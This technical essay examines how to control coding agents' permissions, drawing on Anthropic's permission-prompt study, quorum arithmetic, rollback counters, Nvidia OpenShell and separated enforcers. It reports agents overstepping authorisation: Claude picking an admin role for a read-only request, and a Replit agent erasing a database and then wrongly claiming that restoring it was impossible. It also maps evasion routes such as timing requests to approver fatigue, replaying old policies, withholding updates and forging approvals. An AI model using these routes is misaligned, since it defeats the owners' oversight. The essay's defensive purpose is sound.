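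Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* recommends simulating a transaction before signing it, to preview where the money will go. This helps only if the simulation uses the data the device will sign. CertiK describes the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital in October 2024, in which attackers also showed signers one transaction and sent their devices another. Simulations did not reveal the attack. CertiK recommends using a separate device to check the data and produce a short code that the signer can compare with what the wallet's screen shows.

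The Wilson Center also recommends delaying large withdrawals, which would have given Bybit time to review the transaction. Requiring more signatures would have helped less, because the signers all saw the same falsified website. If A and B both have to approve write access for the coding agent, they should get their descriptions of the request through different software.

### How payment rules handle the same problem

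Banks face this problem every day, and European law specifies which details the customer must approve. Under a rule called dynamic linking, a payment's authentication code must be tied to its amount and payee. The rule comes from Article 5 of the regulation on strong customer authentication under PSD2, the European Union's payment services directive. Gervais notes that the bank must also make the payer aware of both details.

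Customers need both protections. If the bank showed the right details but did not link the code to them, malware could change a payment from €50 to €500 after the customer approved it. A linked code would not help a customer who never saw that the amount was €500.

W3C's Secure Payment Confirmation applies a related idea on the web. As Gervais notes, the specification covers the case where a merchant gives the browser one amount and the bank another. The bank can detect this by comparing the signed details with the payment it is about to make.

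These payment rules are a useful precedent for agents. They work well partly because two fields describe most of what a payer cares about. For write access, the important fields might be the agent, the repository, the branch and the expiry time. A database migration or a deployment needs a different list. Someone has to draw up a list for each kind of action, and if a list omits an important field, the agent can change that field without the approver noticing.

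### How carefully people review requests

Even a perfect display is of little use to an approver who does not read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the coding agent's permission prompts, and Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code asked them to approve, so they seem to review some requests more critically than others.

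A high approval rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. If only 1 request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests. A better test is to insert a request that the reviewer should refuse and check whether they refuse it.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse a dangerous command, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

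The study is strong evidence that permission prompts work badly, but its numbers may not apply to other settings. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an owner would. Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If people who click quickly also see more prompts, they could account for some of the decline. Anthropic also used the study to promote auto mode, its automated alternative to the prompts.

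Tired users can also turn the prompts off. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node.js program to run, which is practically the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Prompting too often can therefore leave a system with weaker controls than prompting less would.

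### Three hundred requests a day

Suppose the owner supervises several agents and receives 300 requests a day. Reviewing each one for 20 seconds takes 100 minutes in total. Over an eight-hour day, a request arrives every 96 seconds on average, so the owner also has almost no uninterrupted time for other work.

Twenty seconds is enough to check a branch name and an expiry time, but not to review code. If each request took five minutes, the owner would need 25 hours to review one day's requests.

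The results of Anthropic's study suggest how many dangerous requests might get through. Assume that the owner catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 50 of the day and 5% among the remaining 250. If one dangerous request arrives at a random point in the day, the chance of catching it is

(50 × 0.17 + 250 × 0.05) / 300 = 0.07

or 7%. This is only a rough estimate, since the testers' sessions were not full working days. But the agent does not have to submit the request at a random time. It could wait until the owner has already answered 50 prompts, or send harmless requests to reach that point sooner. The enforcer should therefore limit how many requests each agent can make.

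### Automated review

Actions can also be reviewed automatically, which avoids fatigue. In auto mode, a separate AI model called a classifier checks actions before they run and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic gave it the same 1,053 dangerous commands, and it blocked 937 (89%). It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

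The commands in this comparison were clearly dangerous. In an earlier Anthropic test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history.

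Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. A classifier is too complex to meet Anderson's requirement that people can analyse and test the enforcer completely. It can usefully block bad requests before they reach the owner, but it should not be able to grant write access on its own.

### The agent's explanation

An agent usually explains why it needs access, and a convincing explanation can lead to a bad decision. For this reason, Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what its classifier sees. Otherwise, the agent might claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier, or that it owned the files it wanted to delete.

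Anthropic tested this choice and found that the classifier became worse at judging cases in which Claude had exceeded its instructions when it also saw the agent's messages and tool outputs. Anthropic added both together, so the test does not show how much of the decline was due to persuasion. The test also measured the effect on a model, and a person might respond differently.

A true explanation can still mislead a human approver. Suppose a coding agent writes, "The login fix is ready and the tests pass. I need brief write access to finish." Every word may be true, but the request might cover every branch. An approver in a hurry could read the explanation and overlook the branch field.

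Anthropic tried removing all context and showing the classifier only the agent's actions. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages.

An approval screen could follow the same principle by showing the owner's original instruction beside the requested action:

| Source | What the screen shows |
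|---|---|
| The owner's instruction | Fix the login bug |
| The structured request | Write access to all branches until 15:00 |

The mismatch is easy to see because the agent wrote neither the instruction nor the labels. Gervais would let the agent explain its recommendation, provided it cannot change the details the system will enforce. Any explanation on the screen should appear below these details and be marked as the agent's.

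Agents can also make a request look as though it came from the owner. When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally appear. Anthropic's classifier checks the task before the handover, while it can still distinguish the agent's task from a user's request. An approval screen should likewise take the owner's instruction from a record that no agent can write to.

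### Approvals that add up

An approver can judge every request correctly and still give the agent access that nobody intended. Suppose the owner approves these changes over one week:

1. The coding agent may write to its own branch, `fix-login`, until Friday.
2. The test service will automatically run the tests on every branch.
3. The test service may write to the main branch, so that it can update the version number.

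Each change has a sensible purpose. But after the third, the agent can add a command to a test on its own branch, and the test service will run that command with write access to the main branch. The agent gets this access even though it wasn't described in any of the requests.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that no algorithm can find such combinations in every possible system. But in a small system with a fixed set of permissions, the enforcer can calculate what each agent could do after a proposed change. For the third request, the screen could then show "coding-agent-7 will be able to write to main through the test service". The calculation depends on the enforcer's information, so it would miss this route if nobody had recorded that the test service runs code from the branches.

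Limits on individual actions need a running total. If an agent can spend up to $500 per purchase without approval, it can make twenty purchases of $490 and spend $9,800. The enforcer has to add up these purchases because the owner never sees any of them.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

The most practical way to improve people's decisions is to ask them to make fewer. The UT Austin lecture sorts actions into five tiers by their consequences and how easy they are to reverse. The last column applies the tiers to the coding agent.

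| Tier | Default control | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Automatic, with narrow credentials | Read the repository |
| Local and reversible | Automatic, with a record of the changes | Edit a private copy and run the tests |
| Shared and reversible | Notify people | Open a draft proposal for a code change |
| External and consequential | A person approves the exact action | Deploy the code to customers |
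| Irreversible or destructive | Two people approve, or someone uses an emergency procedure | Delete the repository and its backups |

If this cuts the owner's daily requests from 300 to 10, the owner can spend five minutes on each and finish in 50 minutes, half the time 300 hurried reviews would take.

Changes to the policy or the approver list belong in the highest tier because the agent may use its new permissions to do something irreversible before the owner restores the old file, even though restoring it is easy. Gervais would also require a fresh approval for actions that are hard to reverse or that send data or money outside the organisation.

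The enforcer has to assign the tier itself, because an agent may be wrong about what is reversible. After the Replit agent erased the live database, it told the user that restoring the data was impossible, but according to UT Austin, the restoration worked. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An agent might treat publishing a file as reversible because it can delete the file later, even though other people may have copied it by then.

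The same command can also belong in different tiers. Sending code to the team's private repository is routine, but sending it to a public one may reveal secrets. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks where the code is going before it allows the command.

Whether an edit is checked can also depend on where the file is stored. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent edit files in the project directory without consulting the classifier, because users can review these edits through version control. An owner who adopts a similar rule needs to exclude any policy files in that directory.

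### Narrow grants and clear requests

Tiers don't work well for tasks that are frequent but too risky to allow without limits. A short-lived grant for a single branch can cover them and might replace dozens of separate approval prompts.

The approval screen must show what a grant allows, since its name may be misleading. In one incident Anthropic describes, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a role that would have given full administrative control over the cloud account, and a classifier blocked it. An approver who saw only the role's name might have missed the problem, but a list of the resulting permissions, such as "delete any server", would have made it obvious.

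UT Austin recommends that the system never treat an unanswered request as approved. It should stop the action and report the reason, the current state of the system and a proposed next step, so that the owner can decide later without reconstructing what happened.

An organisation can test its approvers by occasionally inserting a harmless request that they should refuse, much as Anthropic did in its study. If most approve it, the organisation needs fewer prompts or a clearer screen. Gervais recommends measuring whether approvers understand the requests, how long they take and how many mistakes they make.

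Requests to change the rules should look different from other requests. The device could give them a separate screen layout and use the signed data to show each permission before and after the change. An owner who expects to approve a routine write would then see "coding-agent-7: write access to main, currently no, will become yes" and would have a much better chance of noticing the mismatch than Bybit's signers did.

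## Who can change the rules, and how old rules are kept from returning

A separate screen layout for rule changes is useful only if every rule change has to go through the approval device. Instead of requesting write access to the repository, an agent can look for another change that leads to the same access, and most approval systems contain five such changes.

| Change | What it gives the agent | What should guard it |
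|---|---|---|
| Editing the policy | A rule that allows writes | The approvers' signatures on each version |
| Enrolling a new approver key | An approver that the agent controls | The existing approvers, and proof that the new key is in a separate device |
| Lowering the quorum | Fewer people to deceive | The old quorum, applied to this change as well |
| Restoring an old policy | Permissions that the owner has withdrawn | A hardware counter or nonce |
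| Using the recovery path | New keys, and then all of the above | Physical presence, a delay, or a second group of approvers |

A quorum is a rule that M out of N named approvers must agree. Suppose a policy change needs two of three approvers, but any one of them can enrol a new key. An attacker who controls one approver's key can enrol a second key and approve with both. The log then shows two approvals, even though the attacker compromised only one person's key. The same weakness exists if a single administrator can lower the quorum from two to one. Changing the approver list or the quorum should therefore require at least as many approvals as the most sensitive action those approvers can authorise.

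Because nobody can change the write key's conditions, an owner who wants to replace A or B has to create a new key and set the repository's server to accept it. Anyone who can edit the server's list of accepted keys can do the same, so that list needs as much protection as the approver list it replaced.

### Changes that require someone at the machine

Some changes are rare enough that the owner can require physical presence for them. Macs with Apple's own processors do this for startup security. Each installed operating system has a LocalPolicy, a signed file that sets how strictly the Mac checks that system before running it. A program in the Secure Enclave controls this file, and it checks both the user's credentials and how the main processor started. The strongest process for changing the file has four steps.

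1. The owner turns the Mac off, then presses and holds the power button. This starts recoveryOS, a small separate operating system, in a mode that Apple calls 1TR.
2. The owner authenticates and selects a lower security setting. The password helps to unlock the Owner Identity Key, a private key in the Secure Enclave.
3. The Secure Enclave confirms the credentials and the startup mode, then signs a new LocalPolicy.
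4. At the next start, the Mac's boot code verifies the signature and applies the new setting.

An agent that has taken over macOS cannot hold down the button, and tampering with the recovery system first would not help it. According to Apple's *LocalPolicy signing-key creation and management*, further constraints force recoveryOS to run at Full Security, the strictest level, whatever the main system's settings. They also tie each LocalPolicy to one Mac's chip identifier, so an attacker cannot sign a lax policy on a different Mac and copy it over.

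Not every downgrade needs the long press, however.

| Change | Where a user can make it |
|---|---|
| Accept an operating system with a general signature instead of one made for this Mac (part of Reduced Security) | 1TR or ordinary recoveryOS |
| Allow third-party kernel extensions, add-ons that run inside the operating system's core | 1TR only |
| Run a custom kernel | 1TR only |
| Turn off System Integrity Protection, which restricts changes to macOS itself | 1TR only |
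| Approve a particular kernel extension, once the Mac allows them | macOS |

A setting in the Mac's memory can start ordinary recoveryOS without anyone pressing the button. Malicious software could therefore start the Mac in recoveryOS, where the mildest downgrade is available, although an owner would still have to authorise the change.

The last row of the table matters more for agents. Allowing kernel extensions takes a long press of the button, but after that, users approve individual extensions from inside macOS. An owner who allows extensions once for a legitimate driver therefore loses the button's protection for every later extension and has to rely on macOS to ask before adding one.

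Chromebooks also require someone to be physically present for their most sensitive changes. Write protection on the firmware chip stops software from replacing the code and keys that check everything loaded later. On older models, a person has to open the case and remove a screw to turn this protection off. Newer models have a security chip that controls both write protection and debug access. To open full debug access, someone has to press the power button repeatedly over several minutes, and the Chromebook erases the user's data.

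### A key switch left in the wrong position

A physical control can fail because people leave it open. In 2017, attackers installed malware on Triconex safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers shut down equipment when conditions become dangerous. A key switch on the front determines whether they accept new programs, and somebody had left it in the programming position. The attackers had already reached an engineering computer on the plant's network, so they could load their own code from there. The controllers then detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, which led to the attack's discovery.

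Analysts found that the malware, once installed, gave the attackers access to the controller's memory whatever the key's position, so turning the key back would not have been a complete remedy. An owner who finds such a switch open has to assume that someone may have used it, and reinstall the software.

A better design authorises a single change instead of opening a period when any change is possible. For example, an approval can cover the hash of a new policy and a nonce, so that it is used up when the enforcer installs that policy. If a device must have a programming mode, it should exit that mode automatically and raise an alarm when the mode has been on too long.

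Requiring physical presence also works better on some machines than others. Most servers contain a management controller that lets an administrator press the power button over the network. If the agent can reach that controller, a button press doesn't prove that a person is at the server. On a laptop, the agent can ask the owner to press the button, with a message such as "Hold the power button for ten seconds to finish the update." The owner therefore needs a recovery screen that states plainly what is about to change.

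### How a quorum works

People who manage servers remotely can require agreement between several approvers instead. HSMs have long supported this. In AWS's CloudHSM, for example, an administrator obtains a token from the HSM for a protected operation, and the required number of approvers sign it with their private keys. The HSM verifies the signatures against previously registered public keys and permits the operation. Other HSMs divide administrative authority between smart cards and require M of the N cardholders to insert their cards.

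In these designs, the tamper-resistant device counts the approvals internally. Cloud providers also offer multi-person approval for some operations on accounts and backups, but the provider's own software usually counts the approvals, so the owner has to trust that software and its administrators.

Turnkey, a company that supplies cryptocurrency wallets to applications and AI agents, runs its policy engine in a TEE. A policy can specify which transactions an agent may sign and how many users must approve them. Turnkey's servers outside the TEE can pass requests along but should not be able to change the outcome. A "root quorum" of users can take any action in the account regardless of the policies. If the owner sets that quorum to one and gives the agent a root user's key, the agent can bypass every policy, even if the TEE works correctly.

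### What two out of three is worth

Suppose each approver has a 5% chance of being compromised, and these events are independent. With one approver, an attacker has a 5% chance of being able to approve a policy change. With a quorum of two out of three, the attacker needs exactly two compromised approvers, or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The chance is 0.725%, about one seventh of the risk with a single approver.

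A quorum also affects how often legitimate changes can go ahead. If each approver is available 90% of the time, again independently of the others, the common arrangements compare as follows.

| Rule | Chance that an attacker can approve | Chance that enough approvers are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 90% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 81% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 97.2% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 72.9% |
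| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 99.1% |

Requiring everyone to approve is the safest rule in theory, but it is also the most likely to block an urgent change. Two of three does better than a single approver in both columns, which explains much of its popularity. The last column is optimistic, though, because three colleagues in one office sleep at the same hours and take the same public holidays, so there may be nobody available to approve a change at 3 a.m. Even when all three are at work, the change has to wait for the second person to respond, and it takes up the time of at least two people.

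### Why the approvers may fail together

The 0.725% depends on the approvers being compromised separately. If they all read requests on the same web page, an attacker who alters that page can deceive all of them at once, as happened to Bybit's signers. Let the chance of this be 2%. The attacker then succeeds with probability

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 = 0.027

or 2.7%, almost four times the earlier figure. Requiring all three approvers brings it down only to 2.01%, and no number of additional approvers can bring it below 2%. Money spent on a second, separately built display would do more good than a fourth approver.

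Approvers may share other things that have the same effect, such as a brand of security key with a common flaw, an identity provider, or an administrator who can install software on all their laptops. They may also share the coding agent itself, if several of them use it on their own machines.

Inattention changes the result even more. In Anthropic's experiment, 86.4% of testers approved a clearly dangerous command. If three approvers were that careless, independently of each other, the chance of at least two approvals would be

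3 × 0.864² × 0.136 + 0.864³ = 0.95

or 95%. The quorum does worse than a single approver here, because it lets a majority outvote the one person who noticed the problem. Approvers who may be careless need a rule under which any refusal stops the change until someone has investigated it. Such a veto lets one person block legitimate changes too, but for a change to an agent's permissions, this is usually the cheaper mistake.

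### Old policies with valid signatures

A quorum does not prevent rollback, because the signatures on an old policy stay valid. If version 8 of the policy lets the agent write to the main branch and version 9 withdraws that permission, the enforcer needs a way to tell that version 8 is out of date.

The latest version number has to be kept in hardware that can raise it but never lower it, because an agent that can restore old rules could also restore an old copy of a file that records the number. A TPM provides such counters. Software can delete a counter and create another, but the new one starts no lower than the highest value that any counter on the chip has reached, so replacing a counter does not lower the count.

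The enforcer installs version 9 like this:

1. It verifies the approvers' signatures, which also cover the version number.
2. It reads the counter, which is at 8, and confirms that the new number is higher.
3. It saves version 9 and raises the counter to 9.
4. From then on, it refuses any policy with a number below 9.

If the power fails after the counter has gone up but before version 9 of the file is safely on the disk, the enforcer has only version 8 and must refuse it. The agent then has no access until someone supplies version 9 again. Saving the file before raising the counter avoids this, but both versions are briefly acceptable.

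Apple uses a random number instead of a counter to keep old policies from returning. The Secure Enclave keeps a secret nonce in a protected storage chip, and each LocalPolicy contains the nonce's hash. Whenever the user changes any operating system's policy, the Mac picks a new nonce and re-signs all the policies, so old copies contain the wrong hash. To restore one, an attacker would have to put the old nonce back into the storage chip, but the main processor never sees that value. During a software update, Apple briefly keeps two nonces valid so that the Mac can return to the old system if the update fails.

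The nonce works well when the device signs its own policy. A counter is more convenient when an owner signs one policy for a hundred machines, because each machine can compare the policy's version number with its own counter.

Both designs depend on the enforcer getting a true reading of the TPM's counter. An adversary that controls the host can intercept the enforcer's request and return a false value. To prevent this, the enforcer should ask for a signed reading that includes a fresh nonce. If the TPM is virtual, the hypervisor stores its contents in a file, so restoring an old snapshot of the whole virtual machine also restores the old counter, which matches the old policy. In that case, the counter has to be outside the virtual machine, in a physical chip or a service that the host's administrator does not control.

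Versions also have to match each other. Suppose the owner tightens the policy and removes a dismissed employee from the approver list. If the two files have separate signatures and only the policy has a counter, the agent could combine the new policy with the old list, and the former employee could approve changes again. Apple addresses a similar risk by including a hash of the signed collection of kernel extensions in the LocalPolicy, so an attacker cannot combine one operating system with a collection that the Secure Enclave signed for another. For the coding agent, the simplest solution is to sign the policy, the approver list and the quorum together under one version number.

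### Updates that never arrive

The counter rises only when the enforcer receives a new policy. If the agent controls the network connection, it can hold back version 9. The enforcer still has version 8 and the counter is still at 8, so nothing appears wrong. Designers of software update systems call this a freeze attack.

The usual defence is an expiry time inside the signed policy. If each version is valid for 24 hours, the owner has to sign a fresh copy every day, and someone who withholds an update can keep the old permissions in force for at most one day. An enforcer without a trustworthy clock can instead send a nonce to the owner's policy server every hour and ask for a signed statement of the current version number. If it gets no answer, it stops allowing writes.

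Shorter expiry periods limit the damage but make the system more fragile. With a one-hour limit, an afternoon-long outage of the policy server stops the agent's work for most of the afternoon. An owner can reduce the disruption by letting only the dangerous permissions expire quickly. During an outage, the agent can then still read the repository and run tests on a private copy, but it cannot write to the repository.

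People will not want to approve an unchanged policy every morning, so the owner will probably assign the daily signing to a server with its own key. That key should be able to extend the current version's expiry date but not sign a new version. Otherwise, a key that is online all day could be used to change the policy, just as the approvers' devices can.

### Replacing a lost device

Approvers lose their devices, forget their PINs and leave the company. Every approval system therefore needs a process for replacing a key without using the old one, and an attacker can try to use that process too. It is likely to be the weakest part of the system, because its designers are thinking about how to help a locked-out colleague quickly.

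The arithmetic shows how much it matters. Suppose the two-of-three quorum has the 0.725% risk calculated above, but a help desk can reset the approver list after a phone call, and an attacker has a 3% chance of deceiving the help desk. The combined risk is

1 − 0.99275 × 0.97 = 0.037

or 3.7%, of which the quorum contributes only a small part.

A quorum with a spare member can handle most device losses without a special recovery procedure. If C's device is lost, A and B can remove the old key and enrol a new one by the normal procedure. They should do it soon, because the rule has in effect become two of two, and if B's device is lost as well, nobody can change the approver list. Each approver can guard against this by enrolling a second device in advance and keeping it in a safe, though a thief who opens the safe then has a working key.

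For the remaining cases, a reset can be designed to give an attacker very little. Erasing and reinstalling a Mac from another computer destroys its Owner Identity Key and creates a new one. The Mac also needs a certificate from Apple's server before it can create a LocalPolicy, and the server won't issue one if the registered owner has reported the Mac lost. Apple can also require the password of the registered Apple account, in addition to the local one, before anyone lowers the security settings. The protection then also depends on the security of that account, including any procedure it offers for a forgotten password.

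A policy enforcer could work the same way, starting after a reset with an empty approver list and no credential for the repository. The owner would have to enrol the approvers again in person, and the repository's server would have to accept the enforcer's new key, so an agent that triggered the reset would only stop its own work.

If starting from nothing is impractical, the system could announce a recovery request to every approver and wait 72 hours before carrying it out, so that any of them can cancel it. The announcement must go through a channel the agent cannot interfere with, so email is a poor choice if the agent manages the owner's inbox.

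Organisations often add another recovery route without thinking of it as one. The owner or the organisation can enrol a Mac in a device management service, and the Secure Enclave then accepts that service's authentication for changes to the LocalPolicy in place of a local user's. This is useful for a company with thousands of laptops, but whoever controls the management account can then authorise policy changes on each of them, and an agent that helps the IT department may well have access to that account.

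Enrolling another owner can be similarly loose. When a user installs a second operating system on a Mac, the first system's users must agree to hand over access to the Owner Identity Key. The installer offers to copy an existing user, whose password then protects the key during the handover. If the user declines, the installer protects the key with an empty password. Apple keeps the empty-password option for certain administrative cases and advises copying a user for the most secure handover.

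### Letting the agent draft the rule

Most changes to an agent's policy are much more routine than these. The agent needs one more website or command, and somebody has to write the rule. OpenShell, Nvidia's open-source software for running agents in a sandbox behind a separate policy enforcer, can let the agent draft the rule, though this feature is off by default. Nvidia's *Use Policy Advisor* describes a sequence that would go like this for the coding agent.

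1. The agent tries to write to the repository through GitHub's programming interface, and the enforcer refuses. The refusal states the host, the program, the method and the path, and tells the agent how to propose a rule.
2. The agent can read its current policy and its recent refusals.
3. It sends a proposed rule to `policy.local`, an address that exists only inside the sandbox.
4. The gateway, the component that manages all of the sandboxes, stores the proposal as pending.
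5. A developer reviews it from outside the sandbox and approves or rejects it with a command. The agent receives the reason for a rejection and can submit a narrower rule.
6. The enforcer loads an approved rule without restarting the sandbox, and the agent tries again.

The developer approves a structured rule, and Nvidia treats the agent's explanation only as supporting context. Each proposal belongs to one sandbox, which fits Zheng and colleagues' requirement that, when agents write policies, no agent may affect another's. A proposal cannot open connections to internal network addresses, which a developer has to add by hand.

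The rule can still allow more than it appears to. Nvidia's example lets GitHub's command-line program send `PUT` requests to paths under a repository's `docs` folder. GitHub takes the branch name from the request body, not the path, so a rule that checks only the method and path cannot limit the agent to the `fix-login` branch. The same approval also covers `docs` on the main branch. The documented format for proposals includes no expiry time, so an approved rule presumably stays until someone removes it.

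OpenShell also checks for this kind of mistake with a policy prover. According to Nvidia (2026), the prover uses formal verification, a mathematical analysis of everything a policy permits, to determine whether the permissions stay within limits set by the organisation. If those limits exclude writes to the main branch, and the rules are precise enough to express that, a careless approval cannot permit those writes.

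### Nvidia's test

Nvidia tested the arrangement in a case very close to the running example, by having "challenger" agents try to obtain write access to a protected GitHub repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that, over ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions, an AI reviewer made 416 decisions on the agents' proposals in place of a human developer. It wrongly approved one, a malformed proposal that contained write permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

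The primary report is probably Nvidia's technical post *Add Runtime Controls to AI Agents with NVIDIA OpenShell*, dated 28 September 2026 in *OpenShell*, Nvidia's index of such posts. Blanco (2026) draws on that post in *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* and adds that the challengers had reduced safeguards and spent up to two hours trying to persuade the reviewer.

The reviewer made one error in 416 decisions (0.24%), a far lower rate than that of the human testers in Anthropic's study, although the two tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The sessions lasted nine hours in total, an average of one decision every 78 seconds. An agent that kept up this pace for a week would obtain about 19 wrong approvals at the same error rate, so the reviewer can't be the last safeguard. In this case, the later check kept the mistake from mattering.

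The reliability of that check is uncertain because it was needed only once. Biometric Update does not specify whether OpenShell rejected the policy because it was malformed or because it granted write access. If it was the former, OpenShell might have accepted a well-formed proposal. Twelve sessions without a write are also weak evidence of a low risk. If the agents had a 20% chance of success in each session, they would fail in all twelve about 7% of the time. The experiment came from the company that makes OpenShell, so an independent repetition with more sessions would be valuable.

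### Adding a hardware-held approval key

The challengers mainly attacked the reviewer's judgement, but an agent could also attack the approval command. In Policy Advisor, a developer approves a proposal by running `openshell rule approve` with the proposal's ID, and the gateway accepts the command because it comes from outside the sandbox. An agent that escapes onto the developer's machine can run the command itself.

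The source of an approval matters as much as the sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Salesforce has connected OpenShell to Slack so that users can approve requests for more permissions there. This is convenient, but it adds Slack, the user's Slack session and the connection between the two products to the trusted computing base. Many coding agents can already read and post Slack messages. The gateway's own login is another route to changing the rules. According to Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, gateways could start without an authentication method until version 0.1.6, released on 27 October 2026.

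Ordinary user accounts, set up carefully, can separate an agent from its approver without special hardware. In *TLA-Verus* (2026), AI agents write mathematical proofs about software. The proof-writing agent, the reviewer and a "gatekeeper" have separate Linux accounts with no shared group. The proof-writing agent can hand work to the gatekeeper and read the record of decisions, but it cannot write to that record or open the repository's files. A change reaches the main branch only if both the automatic checks and the reviewer accept it. This stops a software-only adversary with almost no overhead, but it relies entirely on the Linux kernel to keep the accounts apart.

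An approval key in a separate device would protect the decision even from an adversary that controls the host. When the developer approves a rule, the device would display it and sign

H(rule || sandbox || policy version || nonce || expiry)

The enforcer would verify this signature itself before loading the rule, so running the approval command without the device would have no effect. An intruder also could not swap proposals after the review, because the signature covers the rule and not just its ID. The policy version would prevent anyone from adding an old approval to a newer policy, and the expiry would provide the time limit that the proposal format lacks.

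The enforcer should verify the signature itself rather than rely on the gateway. As Abdollahi and colleagues describe OpenShell, users give the gateway both policies and credentials, and the gateway starts each enforcer. If only the gateway checked approvals, an attacker who took it over could send the enforcer any policy. If the enforcer checks them, a compromised gateway could still withhold rules but could not forge them. The gateway might also start an altered enforcer that skips the check, so the repository credential should go only to an enforcer with the expected measurements.

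The hardware key would not have corrected the reviewer's mistake in Nvidia's test, and nobody could carefully review and sign 416 proposals in nine hours. The key makes more sense at the end of the process, for the few proposals that get past both the AI reviewer and the policy prover. The ceiling should change only with a quorum of hardware-held keys, because an agent that can raise it needs just one more careless approval to get write access.

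## Running the policy enforcer on separate hardware

Keys stored in hardware can protect the policy, the approver list and the quorum, but they achieve nothing if the coding agent can reach the repository without going through the enforcer.

### Other paths to the repository

Anderson's first requirement for a reference monitor is that every access goes through it, which is often called complete mediation. This is hard to maintain because creating a credential or connecting another service can open a new path around the monitor.

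| Path | How the agent could use it | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| A forgotten access token | Send code directly to the server | Revoke the token and keep real credentials off the agent's machine |
| A different protocol | Connect over SSH when the enforcer inspects only web traffic | Block every outgoing connection that bypasses the enforcer |
| The repository's storage | Change the files on the server's disk or in a backup | Use separate accounts for storage and backups |
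| A person's open session | Act through a browser in which the owner is logged in | Run the agent on a machine without such sessions |
| Another service | Trigger an automated job that has write access | Limit what the job may do on the agent's behalf |

Such gaps are common. Nvidia's security testers assessed several AI agents over six months, and the company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four recurring failures, including missing limits on outgoing connections and secrets stored in plain text.

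The best place for the check is the repository's server, where most of these paths meet. If the server accepts a write only with a grant signed by the write key, a stray token alone isn't enough to write to the repository. But an agent also uses many other companies' services, and most of them accept any request with a valid API key. For those services, the owner has to give the agent only one network route out and put the enforcer on it.

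Nvidia's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* describes one such arrangement, in which the agent moves from the user's own computer to a managed virtual machine that blocks outgoing connections by default. The agent can then no longer reach the user's browser sessions or forgotten files. In a second phase, a proxy keeps the real credentials out of the agent's process.

### The Therac-25 and its predecessor

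Engineers in other fields have long used separate hardware as a second barrier. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that blocked it when the machine was set up unsafely. The manufacturer left many of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. In their 1993 investigation of the accidents, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reported that the Therac-20's software contained one of the same bugs, but that it only blew fuses on the older machine.

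The interlocks worked regardless of what the software did, and they checked a simple physical condition. A policy enforcer on separate hardware also works regardless of what the agent's software does, but it has to interpret the agent's requests. That takes a good deal of software, which can have its own bugs.

The Therac-20's interlocks also hid the bug, because nobody traced the blown fuses to the software until after the accidents on the newer machine. If a second barrier stops an agent, the owner should find out how the agent got past the first.

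### Where the enforcer can run

The enforcer most commonly runs under the same operating system as the agent. Nvidia calls OpenShell's enforcer the supervisor and describes it as completely separate from the sandbox that holds the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues explain that, in practice, OpenShell may put the two in separate containers and block every network path from the sandbox except the one to the supervisor. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel bug can reach the supervisor too.

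An owner who distrusts the cloud provider can run the agent and the enforcer together in a confidential VM. This protects both from the host, but it doesn't protect the enforcer from the agent, because they still share a kernel. A vendor could truthfully advertise such an enforcer as running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), so a buyer should ask whether the agent runs in the same one.

The third option is to give the enforcer a confidential VM or a device of its own.

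| Placement | If the agent takes over the kernel it runs on | If the host is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Same operating system | The agent controls the enforcer | The host controls the enforcer |
| Same confidential VM | The agent controls the enforcer | The host can only stop the enforcer |
| Separate confidential VM | The enforcer keeps working | The host can only stop the enforcer |
| Separate device, such as a DPU | The enforcer keeps working | The enforcer keeps working, but it controls only the traffic that passes through the device |

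### How Airlock pairs two virtual machines

Abdollahi and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Microsoft, built *Airlock* to show that separate confidential VMs are practical. They used Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), in which a small layer of trusted firmware manages the confidential VMs and prevents the host from accessing them. One VM holds the agent and its tools, and the other, the Airlock VM, holds OpenShell's supervisor, the policies and the real credentials.

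The agent's VM has no usable network card or disk. It reaches the outside only through a socket device for network connections and a file-system device, and the Airlock VM serves both. If the agent takes over its own kernel, it controls the drivers for these devices, but the drivers can only submit requests.

The firmware sets up the pairing.

1. Each VM has a channel policy that identifies the other VM by the hash of its initial contents.
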